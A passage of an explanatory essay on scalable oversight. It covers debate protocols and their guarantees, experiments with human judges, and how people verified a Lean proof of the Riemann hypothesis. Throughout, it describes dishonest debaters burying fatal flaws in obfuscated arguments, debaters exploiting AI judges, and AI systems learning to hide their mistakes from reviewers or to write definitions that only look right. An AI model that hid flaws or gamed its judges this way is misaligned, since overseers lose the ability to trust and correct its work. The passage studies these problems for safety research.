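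A judge who follows this path reads 21 claims, the top one and two on each level below. At ten seconds per claim, that takes three and a half minutes, compared with 5.7 hours for the whole tree. The judge also has less to remember, because they never need a verdict on the branches the opponent passed over. The idealised reviewer described earlier, who takes no notes, would have to remember up to 11 verdicts at once in this tree. Ought's method also gave each judge a single step, but it needed a judge for every step in the tree.

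A split can be faulty even when both subclaims are true, because together they may not establish the claim above. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes a rule that lets the opponent dispute whether the subclaims support the answer, and the debate then continues on that question. They developed the rule while testing debate with people as both debaters and judges. The second expert in Ought's experiment could not raise this kind of dispute.

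This method depends on the opponent choosing branches well. If only one of the 1,024 claims in the bottom row is false and the opponent picks branches at random, a debate has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it, so checking the whole row would be quicker.

### What the proofs guarantee

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how little of a debate a judge has to look at, measured in bits (answers to yes-or-no questions). For the tree above, following the path takes 11 bits, ten for the choices and one for the final fact. Alternatively, the defender can write down a verdict on every claim, and the opponent can point to one that doesn't follow from the two below it. The judge then reads about 10 bits to locate that verdict and 3 more to check it against those two. Doubling the size of the argument adds only one bit, so a million claims would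 take 23. However, these results assume debaters with unlimited computing power and count a claim as one bit however long it takes a person to understand.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) contains the best-known result for debaters with realistic limits. One side writes out its whole argument, the opponent names a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The paper proves that the number of human judgements needed does not grow with the argument's length. The honest side needs only slightly more computing than it took to solve the problem, and it wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The method is called "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

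The proof also extends to questions on which people disagree. In one example, an AI system reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out one study because it has a clear flaw. The system must state how likely a person is to agree that the study is flawed, say 75%. If the opponent objects, a sample of people judge that one study. The system wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

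In this version, the honest side is guaranteed to win at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate raises that figure. The number of human judgements needed depends on how sensitive the final result is to small changes in people's opinions, not on the argument's length. Even if the result is no more sensitive than a single judgement, the formula in the published protocol gives about 20 million judgements for one disputed step. Mathematicians seldom try to minimise the constants in such proofs, and a computer-checked version of this one uses different values, but the theorem still gives no practical estimate of how many people a real debate would need.

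The proofs also rest on some strong assumptions:

- A person with enough time could check the whole argument by reading it.
- The debaters can predict human judgements accurately.
- Small errors in those judgements don't change the result much.

Debate reduces the work only for the judge. The debaters still have to produce and examine all 2,047 claims in the full argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a version people can check may be far too long for an AI system to write, even when the system's own reasoning is short.

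People would judge these debates mainly during training. Afterwards, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would trust a system's answer unless its AI opponent pointed out a flaw. Someone who asks such a system about a heat pump would therefore rely on the opponent to find any flaws, with no human judge involved.

### Flaws that neither side can find

The defender can avoid writing out the full argument by splitting only the disputed claim, as in the tree with 1,024 leaves. But then the opponent has to know which branch contains the flaw. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

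Their simplest illustration is a number more than 600 digits long, used as a challenge in cryptography. A quick test can show that such a number is not prime without revealing its factors, which may be impractically hard to find. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no factors and splits this into the subclaims that it has none below a certain size and none above it. The opponent knows that at least one subclaim is false but can't tell which. Splitting the range again leaves the opponent in the same position.

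The problem also came up in debates between people about physics questions. The dishonest debater would choose a subclaim that sounded relevant and had about a 50% chance of being true if the main answer was wrong, then argue that it supported the answer. After many such choices, the argument was likely to contain a false assumption, but neither debater knew where it was.

The judge can't simply reject any argument that is too complicated to check, because honest arguments can be just as complicated. Two honest trees from the physics debates had around 30 claims each with less than half of the argument filled in. Nearly all the claims in an obfuscated tree are true, so it is hard to tell from an honest tree, where all of them are. To side with the honest debater on a claim at the bottom of the tree, the judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure of it, which Barnes and Christiano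 consider unreasonable. They conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws wouldn't change the answer.

### The prover-estimator reply

Prover-estimator debate is meant to help when neither side can find the flaw. The prover splits a claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives a probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it considers too high or too low, and the debate continues there. A person judges the final subclaim. The prover earns more the further off the estimator was, but only if the prover correctly predicted the direction of the error.

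Suppose one of the 1,024 claims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each claim a 1 in 1,024 chance of being false. The prover picks one, and it is almost certainly true. The estimator was then off by only about a tenth of a percentage point, so the prover gains almost nothing from hiding the flaw.

An honest prover can win under these rules if it can answer every question that comes up and split the claim into subclaims in a stable way. Stability means small doubts about the subclaims create only limited doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of changing, where ρ is a fixed number. ρ is 2 when the conclusion requires two subclaims to be true and 99 when it requires 99, so in the second case even a 1% doubt about each subclaim could overturn the conclusion. The method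 rejects such arguments even when they are correct, because it has no way to distinguish them from obfuscated ones.

The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. At depth d, an honest prover can count on an expected reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), or 1/2,048 when ρ = 2 and d = 10. The estimator has to keep a dishonest prover's extra gains below this reward. The computation this may require grows with the square of the precision, here by a factor of more than four million. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in how the original theorem defined stability.

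*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) describes a simpler method with a guarantee for each individual question. If the opponent shows that a claim depends too delicately on its subclaims, the defender loses. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter most to the result. If the top claim is false, each debate has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of exposing it. The table shows the worst-case average number of debates needed to catch a false claim.

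| What each claim requires | ρ | Depth | Claims on the bottom row | Debates to catch a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two subclaims are true | 2 | 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Most of 99 are true, and the defender says two-thirds are | about 4 | 3 | 970,299 | about 64 |
| Most of 99 are true, and the defender says 50 are | 50 | 3 | 970,299 | 125,000 |

When there is a comfortable majority at every level, random checks save a great deal of work, because a false conclusion requires many false subclaims and a check is likely to hit one. They save no work on the tree in which both subclaims must be true. The paper also proves that no method can do much better if it can use human judgement only by asking people questions. A judge can therefore settle that tree by checking one short path only if the opponent knows where the flaw is.

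### Short debates with human judges

Experiments with people have tested the more basic question of whether hearing two sides helps a judge reach the right answer. Two recent experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer the researchers assign, whether right or wrong.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones. Half of the judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. Two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides over three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question them. The researchers analysed 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions, which lasted about 11 minutes each.

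| Judges and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| All, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| All, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream views, consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical views, consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven points both for judges with mainstream views and for sceptical judges. Consultancy made judges with mainstream views less accurate, largely because wrong advisers talked them out of correct answers. Among sceptical judges, the difference between the two methods could be due to chance.

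Debate's advantage over consultancy also depends heavily on the adviser being wrong half the time. In the published counts, judges accepted the wrong answer in 63% of sessions with a wrong adviser and gave the right answer in 84% of sessions with a right one, compared with 70% for debate. If judges reacted the same way to a more reliable adviser, consultancy would be more accurate than debate once the adviser was right more than about 70% of the time. Debate would still protect better against the remaining wrong answers, which matters most when mistakes have serious consequences.

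*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. The questions were about little-known developments in science and technology, and the researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. Each person judged one debate, and accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%).

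The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but the percentages imply that 92 people judged these debates, too few to show that the final score of 57.6% is better than guessing. The debate group also started ten points lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. The nine-point difference between their final scores could be due to chance.

In another of the experiments, judges read the debate and then discussed the question in small groups. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% before the debate to 63.0% after it, and was 62.2% after the discussion. Combining judges' separate votes worked better. When the researchers reanalysed the data and weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Several people checking the same dispute may therefore do better if they don't discuss it first.

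All of these debates were very short. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, each debater had three turns of at most 100 words, so a judge read at most 600 words. The limit was meant to keep people's attention. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which used an AI judge, found that limits of up to 150 words kept debaters from exploiting the judge during training. But the same limits can stop a critic from explaining a subtle error in enough depth.

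More rounds of debate may not help much, at least when the judge is a model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge on programming and logic problems. Debate helped in three of them. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided most of the benefit.

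### Judges who already trust the answer

In both human experiments, judges saw two opposing arguments without knowing which answer the AI system would have given by itself. In everyday use, a reviewer usually sees the answer first. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied how this affects checking. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each, with two possible answers per question, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Participants saw an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4, knowing that the model was right most of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received the model's suggestions for what to look into.

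The model was right 75% of the time. Participants were right 74% of the time without its suggestions and 73% with them, so they would have done as well by accepting every answer. After their research, they were more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose less in those cases. Many treated finding no contradicting evidence as confirmation. Specialists reviewed the suggestions for the questions the model got wrong and thought only 39% of those suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

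A debate opponent could counter this tendency by presenting the contradicting evidence. A preliminary experiment with 192 people gives only weak support for that. Participants who could question an older model, GPT-3.5, were right 69% of the time. Those who also read one argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, while the model alone scored 75%. Neither argument was followed by a reply, so the experiment didn't test a longer exchange. But Recchia and colleagues knew of no experiment in which a method of this kind had helped human judges do better than they did with a leading model that only argued for its own answer.

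### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge can also pick the right side of a debate without understanding the flaw. If judges reward objections for sounding convincing, training will teach the opponent to raise convincing objections, whether or not they are sound. None of the debate experiments above measured how well judges locate errors, but in *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) measured how well experts do so in long answers. They collected solutions and arguments in which specialists had marked the errors, then tested whether models and other experts could tell if the reasoning was correct and describe what was wrong with it.

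The table gives the experts' results. The verdict score (F1) runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a judge accepts most of the correct material and little of the flawed material.

| What the experts judged | Verdict score | Flaws described correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Whole solutions to medical questions | 0.55 | 34% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 0.89 | 60% |
| Arguments that are right about the program for the wrong reasons | not measured | 26% |
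| Single sentences about law | 0.91 | 59% |
| Single sentences about surgery | 0.94 | 85% |
| Single sentences about Lojban | 0.92 | 87% |

Experts who judged arguments about programs usually reached the right verdict, but they missed or misdescribed the problem in 40% of the flawed arguments. The hardest cases were arguments with a correct conclusion but faulty reasoning. The best model correctly described only 40% of the flaws in these arguments, and the experts did worse. The grading may explain some of these failures, because a language model decided whether two descriptions referred to the same error, and experts often disagreed about what was wrong.

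The results for surgery and Lojban are encouraging for debate, because an opponent who points to one sentence gives the judge a similar task. But the subjects differ, and the surgery score combines the votes of three clinicians on only 39 flawed sentences. A fair comparison would give the same experts the same argument with and without the disputed sentence marked.

### How much of the saving people have tested

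In the experiments on COVID-19 and on science and technology, the debaters argued about the whole claim in a short exchange, and the judge could read all of it. These studies therefore provide no evidence that people can check a large argument by reading a small part of it. They do suggest that a short exchange between two sides helps people judge a claim, with gains of 7 and 16 points over their initial answers. Barnes and Christiano's structured debates did narrow a dispute one branch at a time, and people encountered obfuscated arguments in those debates.

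Testing whether this method reduces the judge's work would require large arguments with known errors. Some judges would see the whole argument, and others would see only the path an opponent chooses. Only some of the opponents would know where the error is. According to the proofs, for a tree like the one with 1,024 leaves, the judge would need to check one claim if the opponent knows where the error is, but would save no work if the opponent doesn't.

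## The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis: what people still had to read

In a debate, the judge checks one disputed step and relies on the opponent to have picked the right one. A computer can check every step of an argument written in a formal language, so nobody has to guess where a flaw might be.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model, Claude. It came as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematics, with no version for people to read. At ten seconds a line, reading it would take more than 20 years of full-time work. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.)

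The hypothesis, from 1859, is about the zeta function, which turns one complex number into another. A complex number has a real part and an imaginary part. According to the hypothesis, the function equals zero only at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at inputs whose real part is ½. The positions of the zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

### What the checkers did

Ordinary proofs leave out steps that an expert can fill in. In a formal proof, a computer checks every step against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Lean does this in two stages. A large program expands the author's text, with its shortcuts, into elementary steps. A much smaller program, the kernel, then accepts a step only if it follows by a fixed rule from axioms, definitions or results it has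 already accepted. The author therefore doesn't have to be reliable, because the kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow.

Alpöge's proof was already in Lean, so other people only had to run the checkers. Checking took much longer for the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced that proof in 1998. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*, twelve referees spent four years on it and were still only 99% sure it was correct. Hales then led a project to check it by computer, which took from 2003 to 2014. Most of that time went into writing the proof formally.

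A kernel can have bugs, and Lean's had one that could have let a false proof through. Different programmers have therefore written kernels in different languages, which are unlikely to share the same bug. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded how several of them handled this proof. Nanoda accepted all of it in 28 minutes. Con-leche took just over three minutes, and comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem if standard set theory is sound. Lean4lean ran out of its allotted steps on five of the 175,187 files, but accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit.

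Rubinstein repeated the main checks at the University of Waterloo and found no errors (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Rubinstein also scanned the source files for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption.

Both mathematicians ran their checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model wrote the proof. Claude only ran programs that give everyone the same result. Relying on its opinion of the proof would have been a serious weakness. Rubinstein published the scripts, and dozens of people compiled the code and got an identical file.

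### What people still had to check

A checker confirms that a theorem follows from certain axioms. People have to confirm that it is the right theorem and that the axioms are acceptable. In Mathlib, the hypothesis takes up one line, which in words is:

For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is ½.

Even this line has details that a reader could misread. It uses n + 1 instead of n because Lean's natural numbers start at 0. It excludes 1 because Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, even though the zeta function has no value at 1.

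Alpöge did not write this line. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that added it and the definitions behind it to Mathlib more than a year before the proof. Experts had vetted the line, and nobody could have adjusted it to suit this proof. Two separate programs then confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly this theorem.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified only the theorem for the original Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge and Claude also proved the generalised hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions. Its statement came with the proof, so readers could not rely on earlier vetting. Rubinstein published the exact wording and explained why it means what it should. There was little to read. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, shows that two short files contain everything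 the proof is meant to establish, and the other 175,185 files only support them.

People need to check the axioms because an author can add new ones. Someone could declare the Riemann hypothesis an axiom and then "prove" it in one line, and Lean would accept the result. Sutherland and Rubinstein therefore used Lean to list every axiom the proof uses. There were three, all standard in Lean. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other.

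People still have to trust the checkers. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof could be wrong only if all of these programs had unnoticed bugs.

### A correct proof of the wrong theorem

Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are primes two apart, such as 11 and 13. They write the theorem like this:

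For every number N, there are primes p and q, both larger than N, that differ by at most 2.

There are infinitely many primes, so the proof can use one larger than N for both p and q. They differ by 0, which is at most 2. Lean would accept this because every step is sound, but it shows nothing about twin primes, because the statement mistakenly omits the requirement that p and q be different.

A mistake that makes the theorem false does less harm. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The real theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3, but the faulty version allows zeros. That version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so no proof of it will pass.

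The mistake can also be in a definition. The usual formula for the zeta function, 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ and so on, works only when the real part of s is above 1, and mathematicians extend the function to other numbers by a different method. Suppose an author used the formula where it works and set the function to 1 everywhere else. That function never equals zero, so the hypothesis would be true only because there would be no zeros to check, yet the one-line statement of the hypothesis would look the same. Loeffler and Stoll used Mathlib's definitions to prove a classic theorem about primes, which is some evidence that the definitions are correct.

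People can easily mistake what a Lean file proves. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in around 38 of those papers with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to settle a conjecture from 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees Lean code with a paper may assume that a computer has checked the main result.

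The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was also unusually easy to read, because Mathlib already contained the definitions. Buzzard describes a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, that depends on more than 10,000 lines of new code. At ten seconds a line, reading them would take about 28 hours. The company Axiom produced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of an important kind of algebraic structure. The definitions needed to understand that theorem take up about 5,600 lines of an AI-generated library. They include definitions of the sporadic groups, which belong to none of the infinite families, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

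Buzzard considers the proof the best evidence that the theorem is stated correctly. If a wrong definition had left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and could not be proved. But a definition loose enough to let in extra groups would leave the theorem true but weaker, and the proof would still pass.

### Assurance without understanding

At first, Alpöge's proof assured mathematicians that the conclusion followed but did not help them understand why. Daniel Litt, a mathematician quoted in ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, called it "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understood it yet. That included Alpöge, who admitted he was not an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

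Knowing that a theorem is true is useful by itself. Mathematicians had proved large parts of number theory on the condition that the generalised hypothesis was true. Those results now hold without the condition, and people can use them without understanding Alpöge's proof. But most mathematicians already expected the hypothesis to be true, and wanted a proof mainly for the new ideas it would contain. Understanding also matters when circumstances change. A householder given only a certified "no" to the heat pump would not know how cheap electricity would have to become for the answer to be yes.

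People began trying to recover the ideas at once. According to a rough outline by Alpöge, the proof adapts a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov about a simpler version of the problem. Stepanov's argument uses a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers, so Alpöge and Claude replaced it with a long chain of other transformations. Rubinstein wrote a guide with the help of three AI systems, posting a 164-page version the day after the announcement and a 265-page version the day after that. The guide shows how the hypothesis follows from one main inequality about prime powers, and works through the simplest case in full. It reduces the inequality to thirteen further claims, none of which it proves outright.

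With a guide like this, a reader can follow the top level of the argument and leave the lower levels to Lean. However, the guide is in ordinary mathematical language, so people still have to check that its claims match what the Lean code proves. The map of the code labels files by area of mathematics, but a program assigns these labels, and they match a language model's classification of the files only about half the time. Both reading aids could mislead someone about the proof even if the proof is correct.

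On 25 November, a version of about 76,000 lines appeared, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed that it is correct too. It is over 200 times shorter than the original, and at ten seconds a line, one person could read it in about five weeks. Its main ideas should be easier to find, but a reader of Lean code still has to work out why each step is there. Four days later, Datta (2026) wrote in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that translating the proof into ordinary mathematics might take a while. In December, IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard thought no human fully understood the proof yet. Developers might also train models to write proofs that people can follow, though the prover-verifier experiments used only school maths.

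### How far the arrangement extends

Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, argues that people should check the question and let a machine check the answer. A reviewer then needs to keep in mind only the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, however long the proof is. Miranda accepts that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof, but thinks checking a statement takes far less work than checking a proof. The Riemann hypothesis example supports this, though the 5,600 lines of definitions for finite simple groups suggest that checking a statement can still take a lot of work.

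Miranda also expects the approach to work well beyond mathematics, because most of what people care about, even love, could in principle be expressed mathematically. In the heat pump example, a checker given the pump's efficiency and the prices of gas and electricity would immediately reject the claim that the bill will fall. But someone has to decide which other considerations to include, such as the effect on the house's value, and a checker can't tell that one is missing. People are not reliable at this either. In the experiment on apartment prices, seeing the model's calculation did not help people notice what it left out.

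The outcome of AI-generated research on AI safety also depends on judgements like this. Bowkis and colleagues contrast crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, with fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criterion of success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy for people, such as telling whether a picture contains a bus. Others are hard to judge, such as deciding whether a system that passes an honesty test will stay honest when nobody can safely observe it. A researcher could write "systems that pass this test are honest" as an assumption in Lean, and a checker would confirm whatever followed from it, but people would still have to judge whether the assumption was true.

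Miranda could fairly reply that assumptions are what people should be checking. But Bowkis and colleagues expect people to do this badly. AI systems trained on human approval learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes are mostly ones that reviewers miss. Some may also be unlike human mistakes. For example, a reviewer might not think to check whether an AI agent had named a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

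A proof checker rejects an invalid step no matter how convincing it looks. But people still have to approve the statement being proved, so an AI system that writes its own definitions could learn to write ones that only look right. The original Riemann hypothesis did not carry this risk, because people had written the statement before the proof existed. The risk is harder to rule out when the definitions come from an AI-generated library.

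Bowkis and colleagues are making a prediction, and they acknowledge that many of the mistakes current models make are fairly easy to catch. In safety research, though, even a rare mistake could do serious harm. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, and later experiments showed they were wrong. But if researchers wrongly conclude that an AI system is safe, a company may release it before anyone finds the error.

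One of their proposals resembles the shortened Riemann proof. An AI system would condense a large body of research into a few new studies for people to read, and developers would score it on how well another AI system could predict the original conclusions from those studies. Rubinstein could run the 76,000-line proof through a checker to confirm that it still proved the theorem, but a high score for condensed research would show only that the new studies preserved the original conclusions, whether or not those were correct.
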